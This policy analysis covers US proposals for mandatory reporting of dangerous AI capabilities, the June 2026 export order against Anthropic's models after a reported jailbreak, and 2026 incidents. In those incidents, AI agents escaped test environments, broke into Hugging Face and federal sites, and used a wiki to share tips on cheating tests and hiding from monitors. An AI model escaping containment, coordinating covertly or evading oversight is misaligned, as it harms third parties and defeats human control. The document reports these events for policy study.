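A hypothetical timeline shows how much warning each kind of rule guarantees. Suppose that on January 1, 2027 (day 0), a very large developer discovers that a model its staff already use can break into well-defended computer networks. The company plans to give the model to trusted partners on June 1 and release it to the public on July 1. It has just sent its latest quarterly summary, and it reports as late as the rules allow. Suppose also that BIS has finalized its 2024 rule, with notices due at the end of each quarter, and that the July version of the FRONTIER Act is fully in force.

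| Rule | Latest date by which the government must hear | How it would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Never | The company may offer access up to 30 days before the partner release, so from May 2 |
| 2024 BIS proposal | About April 30 (day 119) | Answers to the questions BIS sends after the quarterly notice |
| California's SB 53 | About April 1 (day 90) | Quarterly summary to the state; no incident report |
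| FRONTIER Act, July version | About April 1 (day 90) | Quarterly summary to the Commerce Department; possibly an earlier report from the evaluator |

The BIS date could be much earlier. If the company were still answering questions about the previous quarter on January 1, it might have to include the new result by the end of the month.

The company could leave the finding out of either April 1 summary if it judged the danger less than catastrophic, because both summaries cover only catastrophic risk. In California, the summary would go to a state emergency office, which may forward it to the federal government but does not have to.

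Under the FRONTIER Act, the private evaluator could report well before the quarterly deadline. If it learned of the capability on January 1 and decided that day that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Under Secretary by January 8. If it judged a catastrophe imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary by January 4. Neither deadline would start if the company didn't disclose the capability and the evaluator didn't ask about it.

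New York's 72-hour deadline would not start on January 1 either, because a test result is not an incident. Suppose that on February 10 the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone. If the developer noticed that day, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by February 13, after the attack had already happened. California's deadline would probably still not start unless the model had also deceived its developer.

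A small amendment would change these dates more than the choice between statutes does. If Congress added serious findings from capability tests to the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents, the deadline in the example would move from April 1 to January 4, giving defenders 87 more days. Congress would have to define "serious", or let the regulator define it, because otherwise the office would receive more routine test results than it could handle.

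### Which functions need Congress

The president can set up much of the 2024 design by order. The table compares what an order, an existing statute and a new statute could each do.

| Function | President's order alone | Existing statute | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive voluntary reports | Yes, with an agency's current staff and money | Not needed | Could create and fund a dedicated office |
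| Assign lead agencies | Yes | Not needed | Could stop a later president from changing them by order |
| Require capability reports | No | Partly, under Section 705 if Congress renews it | Yes |
| Test models before release | Only if the developer agrees | Through contracts, for models the government buys | Yes |
| Forward confidential reports to defenders | Only if the company agrees | Under Section 705, only after a presidential finding | Could set simpler rules |
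| Protect companies that share reports from antitrust suits | No | Partly, under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Yes |

Congress is most needed to create a duty to report and protection from lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would impose duties but leave unclear how a warning would reach a utility. Even if one of them became law, a president would therefore probably have to order agencies to pass reports on.

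### Delay

The obvious objection to relying on Congress is that it is slow. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three more AI bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

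Even after Congress passed a law, a warning system could take months to start. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until December 28 to open the channel for incident reports. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be January 2029 if he signed it on the same day. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the act's biggest problem.

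Supporters reply that only a law can bind every company. Schiff (2026) made this argument in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups told Senate leaders in a letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary promises but expected them to fall short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

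The delay gives a president good reason to act while Congress debates, but it doesn't justify forgoing legislation, since the voluntary framework can keep running until a law replaces it. Lawmakers could also have the reporting duty take effect before the rest of a bill, because companies can submit the test results they already have without waiting for the government to license evaluators or write safety standards.

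### Rules that date quickly

A statute can also lock in a rule that soon becomes outdated. The researchers wanted their computing-power threshold to be adjustable in either direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. If smaller models became equally dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law. Specialised biological tools would probably stay outside it too.

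Congress can avoid this by giving an agency wider discretion. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department choose which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts, and Jacobs said her bill would adapt as the technology changes. But wide discretion gives companies less certainty and lets an administration that dislikes the law apply it to very few models. A threshold that officials could raise or lower, with a public explanation each time, seems a reasonable compromise.

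### Conflict with state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning incident reports, audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gave the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the bill targeted.

In June more than 200 state legislators, almost equally divided between the parties, had already asked Congress to remove the same idea from the earlier draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that it would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill would make an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger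 powers.

Sponsors of the July bill wanted a single national framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). This would help a warning system because a company dealing with an emergency could file one report instead of four, and one office would see every case.

None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. That removes the states' main objection, but it leaves companies with several forms and deadlines for the same event. Other states could reduce this duplication, without Congress canceling any state's law, by copying California's rule and accepting a report that meets an equivalent federal standard.

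### The president's signature

Any bill also needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will need many Republican votes to reach two-thirds. The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements all year, and Trump may not want a law dictating how he runs them.

Some signs suggest that Trump might accept a warning system created by Congress. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Moran has urged his fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trump would also have to concede less to accept a bill that only required reports than one that licensed models.

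Lawmakers could also add a reporting requirement to a law the president needs. The Defense Production Act is the natural candidate, because its main powers expire on December 11 and the administration uses them for energy projects it favours. A clause stating that Section 705 covers dangerous AI capabilities would settle most of the dispute over the 2024 BIS proposal. BIS could then require the reports without waiting for Congress to agree on a new regulator.

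## How far existing powers reach: the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to take two AI models off the market, the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter, and by midnight Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide.

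### From a test result to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

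Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him, including those from other companies.

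Other accounts suggest that Amazon's concerns reached the administration less by accident. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a source who described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and none mentions a formal reporting channel.

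The two sides disagree more sharply about the next day. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had only about a day to respond.

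The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

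Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it tested, so officials who had Amazon's report could check the claim.

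### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

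He ended the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the government's need for an emergency order is less clear.

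Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's public version is more detailed. It promised to:

- give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
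- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research

Lutnick wrote that the department could impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

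### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

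CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced a general release, and it launched the model two days later. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

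OpenAI had received no export order, so it could legally have refused. The GPT-5.6 release suited an early-warning system better than the Anthropic order did. Officials examined the model before its public release, while selected partners could already use it. The June 12 letter led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it for defence.

### The legal basis for the letter

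The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters normally check published rules to see whether a product needs a licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader rule.

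Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

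The military-intelligence rule is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. The law firm Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person in the world. Chinese military intelligence would probably like to have Mythos 5, and the firm accepts that the model's reported hacking skills give officials a factual basis for that worry. But Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, complained that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

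Section 4817 has no list of countries, but it requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies a technology for control. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). He probably needed the regulation to act at once by private letter and the statute to cover people from friendly countries. A court might not let him combine the two to get both speed and breadth.

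The letter also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting them to China.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things BIS might be trying to control. Controlling each would affect different people, and export law fits some better than others.

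| What BIS would control | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with, for example, a cyber attack | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
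| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because users receive answers and never receive the model |

Lutnick's letter made the broadest of these claims, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the claim stretches the regulations considerably. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets a reply over the internet and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) describes users abroad as gaining access to a capability without the technology leaving the United States.

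BIS had also told cloud companies much the same thing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. A vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means, and the advisory opinions are much better evidence because BIS wrote them and companies planned their services around them.

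The government's best reply would be that access to a model's answers amounts, over time, to access to its technology. Through distillation, a rival can train its own model on those answers and copy some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from its deemed-export rule. This is a good argument about the text of the regulations, but it doesn't reduce the threat of distillation. Because distillation takes a great many questions, BIS could address it by limiting bulk use, without stopping an individual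 user such as a Canadian lawyer from asking a question.

The theory about dangerous answers avoids the problem of "release", because the user receives the answer. If an answer contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, BIS could say the company had exported that information. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without naming any type of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help produce.

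The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, which gave Anthropic another possible defence. Fable 5 had been open to anyone for three days, but the exemption seems a poor fit because Anthropic had made only the service public and kept the software on its own servers. It would also have been awkward to argue both that users never received the model and that the company had published it. The exemption would hardly help with Mythos 5, which had gone only to selected partners.

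The exemption fits open-weight models much better, so an "is informed" letter is probably least useful against them. The voluntary framework reportedly excludes them too.

BIS could give its controls a stronger legal basis by publishing them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list models above a stated technical threshold under 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules. Every developer would then know which capabilities concerned the government. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. Emergency economic powers would be a weaker basis, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

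### The lawsuit and the courts

No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded both its authority under the 2018 Act and its emergency economic powers, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Without a ruling against it, BIS can try the same legal theory again.

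The next challenger would have a difficult case. In the 2018 Act, Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive branch about threats to national security. On June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, who used to work on national security law at the Justice Department, called the government's authority "plausible". He already doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export.

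Courts defer to the executive on national security mostly over questions of fact, so a judge could accept that Fable 5 was dangerous and still decide independently whether answering a prompt is an export. Courts sometimes accept an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulations, but they are much less willing to when the interpretation is new and surprises people who relied on the old one. The cloud opinions would make that a serious problem for BIS.

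Even on questions of fact, the government has to produce some evidence. In Anthropic's separate suit over its designation as a supply-chain risk, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". The designation rests on different law, but the description suggests that officials should assemble their reasons before they act.

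### Fast action without published criteria

Amazon's finding reached the treasury secretary two days after Fable 5's release, and the government acted a day later. It would be hard to make a formal system faster. But the warning got through quickly because the head of one of the world's largest companies was already talking to the White House. A university researcher with the same finding would not have had that access.

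No coordinator assessed how severe the reported problem was, either. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no standard for when to act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work an attack would still require, and how easily others could discover the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. Officials might have disagreed, but with a common scale they would have had to explain why.

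The government's response also hurt defenders. Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, even though the safeguard bypass Amazon had reported was for Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the information Amazon's researchers obtained was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. A researcher quoted by the R Street Institute called the response "an own goal" if its aim was defence.

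Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He denied it was "based on a phone call" and said it followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said BIS did not need their approval for an "is informed" letter. He added that companies that ignored the voluntary framework now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

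The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a company could not have known about this rule in time to obey it. It also argues that if other companies' models had similar cyber capabilities, Lutnick should have written to those companies too. The R Street Institute doubts that such an order can be enforced. Users don't give their nationality when they open an account, cheap software can hide their location, and nothing in the order prevents an American from forwarding a model's answers abroad. It also expects later administrations to use the same power against any AI company they find inconvenient.

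Kessler has a point about speed, since a jailbreak can spread online in hours and the government cannot spend months consulting before it responds. But phoning three other departments would have taken very little time. Secrecy may also be sensible while a flaw is unfixed. Still, neither speed nor secrecy explains why the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the flaw the company was supposed to fix, or why Lutnick ended the order without publishing criteria for the next one.

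The R Street Institute also accuses the administration of imposing the mandatory approval that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier in Executive Order 14409. This overstates the legal case, because the executive order left existing powers such as export controls intact. The accusation is still reasonable as a complaint about fair notice, since a developer reading the executive order in early June would have had little reason to expect Lutnick's letter.

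### Whether a licence power can produce reports

A licence requirement mainly restricts what a company may do, but BIS can also use it to get information. An applicant must describe the item and who will receive it, and BIS can require regular reports as a condition of approval. The Commerce Department can also demand records and other information from companies covered by the 2018 Act, but only to enforce export controls.

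A chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. It exempts qualifying shipments to customers with US headquarters if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could similarly exempt an AI model from licensing if its developer promptly reports dangerous test results. But the chip rule controls physical hardware, even where it deals with remote access. BIS would first have to establish that it can require a licence for a model.

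The bargain would also depend on an export. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally and let only Americans handle its weights would export nothing, so it would have nothing to report. If BIS listed the weights, a developer would need permission before its foreign researchers could work on them, and the request might alert the government months before release. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could keep out the people needed to fix a model's problems and drive away foreign talent.

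Of everything the June order produced, Anthropic's commitments come closest to compulsory capability reports. Early access would let officials discover new capabilities themselves, and they would learn about jailbreaks and misuse from the promised notices. But the commitments bind only Anthropic, and the government has not disclosed their full terms. If Anthropic breaks them, the government's main threat is another licence requirement, which a court might strike down. While it remains in force, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a more direct way to get reports, because officials can use it to ask about a model without first restricting access to the model.

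## Whether companies report early enough without a legal duty

A president has little reason to risk a lawsuit over compulsory reports if developers would warn the government anyway. Supporters of voluntary reporting think they would, because companies want officials' trust and help. Sceptics expect companies to share information that does them little harm but hold back warnings that would delay a release or embarrass them. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, said in July that "we cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information".

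Egan, Michaels and Withers concluded in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report, that voluntary sharing between developers and the federal government already faced hurdles. They expected it to become inadequate as companies had more to lose from transparency. They thought companies lacked both the security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the national interest. The government is behind the few companies that understand the technology, so officials may not know what to ask for.

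The prediction that companies will have more to lose from reporting is plausible, because tests of more capable models will produce more results that could delay a release or help a competitor. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested that prediction.

### When officials learned of the 2026 incidents

In each of these incidents, models in training or under test went beyond their limits on the internet or on other people's systems. The table gives the dates that companies, officials and reporters have made public. "Unknown" means nobody has published a date.

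| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When US officials heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | About two months, including part of June | Unknown; staff said they had known for weeks | Unknown | September 4–5 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20, after signs from late May | By July 23 | July 21 |
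| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Unknown | After July 21 | Unknown | By August 4 |
| OpenAI model attacks a real website in a contractor's test | Unknown | By July 29 | Unknown | August 4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models exceed their limits in a British government test | July 25–28 | July 28 | Unknown | August 4 |
| Meta model breaks into a real company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
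| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on federal websites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI warned the agencies involved | September 25 |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches the internet | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Unknown | By September 26 |

The column on US officials matters most for an early-warning system, and it is nearly empty. For the Hugging Face break-in, Rozen of Reuters reported on July 23 that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed. The White House official who confirmed this did not say when he was briefed. The same day, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face, the victim, had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

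OpenAI's July 21 announcement (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention telling any government agency. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company in August to ask whether it had, and complained on September 2 that its reply named no agency (Casar, 2026). OpenAI may still have told officials privately. It said on September 5 that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such issues, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

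Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered them on August 4. Meta disclosed its case in the week before August 10, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta had told a model to hack a fictitious company, but it broke into a real one whose website used the same name.

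According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), both companies blamed the same contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had a very similar case with Irregular. A coordinator that heard about one case could have told all of Irregular's customers to check their tests that day.

A legal duty would not have made Anthropic report its cases earlier, because the company didn't know about them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That is a good argument for sharing of any kind.

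Government testers can also be slow to report incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed on July 28 that models in its test had gone beyond their limits, and contained the activity within about an hour. But it did not tell OpenAI until August 3, according to OpenAI (2026), and both published accounts the next day.

### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of a warning that was not passed on. On May 26, agents in training exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. The agents had also been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its researchers.

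On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The responders shut it down, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw.

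Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and told Hugging Face that day. It told the public on July 21.

JFrog heard about the flaw within a day because the software industry has an established custom of reporting flaws privately. There is no such custom for reporting something more alarming, that a model had found and exploited an unknown flaw by itself. The cyber scenario in the Federation of American Scientists memo involves a similar discovery. If OpenAI had sent a general warning on July 5, Hugging Face would have had six days to prepare.

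A legal deadline might have produced that warning. Under the 72-hour rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report by July 8 if it had good reason on July 5 to believe it had lost control of a model. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The team that had seen signs in May evidently hadn't made them aware.

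This case is weaker evidence of bad incentives than it first appears, because much of the delay came from poor communication inside the company, and a company can't report what its managers haven't understood. A legal duty to report could still help indirectly, since fines for late reports would give companies a stronger reason to get strange findings from researchers to managers quickly.

OpenAI was also in unusually close contact with the government during these weeks over the release of GPT-5.6, and agents running a GPT-5.6 model then took part in the break-in. If OpenAI did not mention the May and June escapes in those talks, even close cooperation over a release did not lead it to tell the government what was happening in its research systems.

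The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so it fell outside the voluntary framework. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) proposes that the White House extend the framework to internal models, which were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026. The president could do this without Congress.

### Silence about the German wiki

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after learning of it. It was much slower to disclose an incident that few outsiders had noticed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months to DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site. Many of the edits were tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted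 a workaround for the others.

The agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site. The independent researchers who pieced the story together inferred from this that staff had found out and shut the agents down. After Reuters reported the episode, OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not publicly disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

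Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, but this does not fully address the complaint, which was about executives. The company also argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

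The lack of a standard is a fair point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders, but a hijacked wiki may not have seemed critical. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events either.

Nolan reports that EU rules, by contrast, give developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

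This is the best evidence so far that a legal duty changes what a company tells a government, because the company and the incident were the same. The evidence would be much stronger if the Commission had said when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it only after Reuters called, the European duty did not produce an early warning either.

According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm someone else, while those inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. This explanation fits both cases. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in when OpenAI discovered who was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long.

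### The September pause

OpenAI disclosed more incidents on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that over the summer, the company's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Education Department, agents found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI warned the agencies, but the date of the warning is not public, even though the incidents affected the government itself.

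A few hours later, OpenAI announced it had paused training of its latest models. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

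OpenAI stopped that training run and then extended the pause to all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The pause ended on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Supporters of voluntary reporting can fairly cite this case, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work and told the public within six days, although no American law required it to. But it was under heavy pressure by then. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and accused the company of withholding details of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The September disclosure may reflect a lasting change in the company's habits,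 or only the risk of staying silent that month.

### Where voluntary sharing worked

Government testers have found serious flaws that developers then fixed quickly. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. The testers found a way past its safeguards that worked about half the time and would have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). British testers were also checking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and met with the company about once a week.

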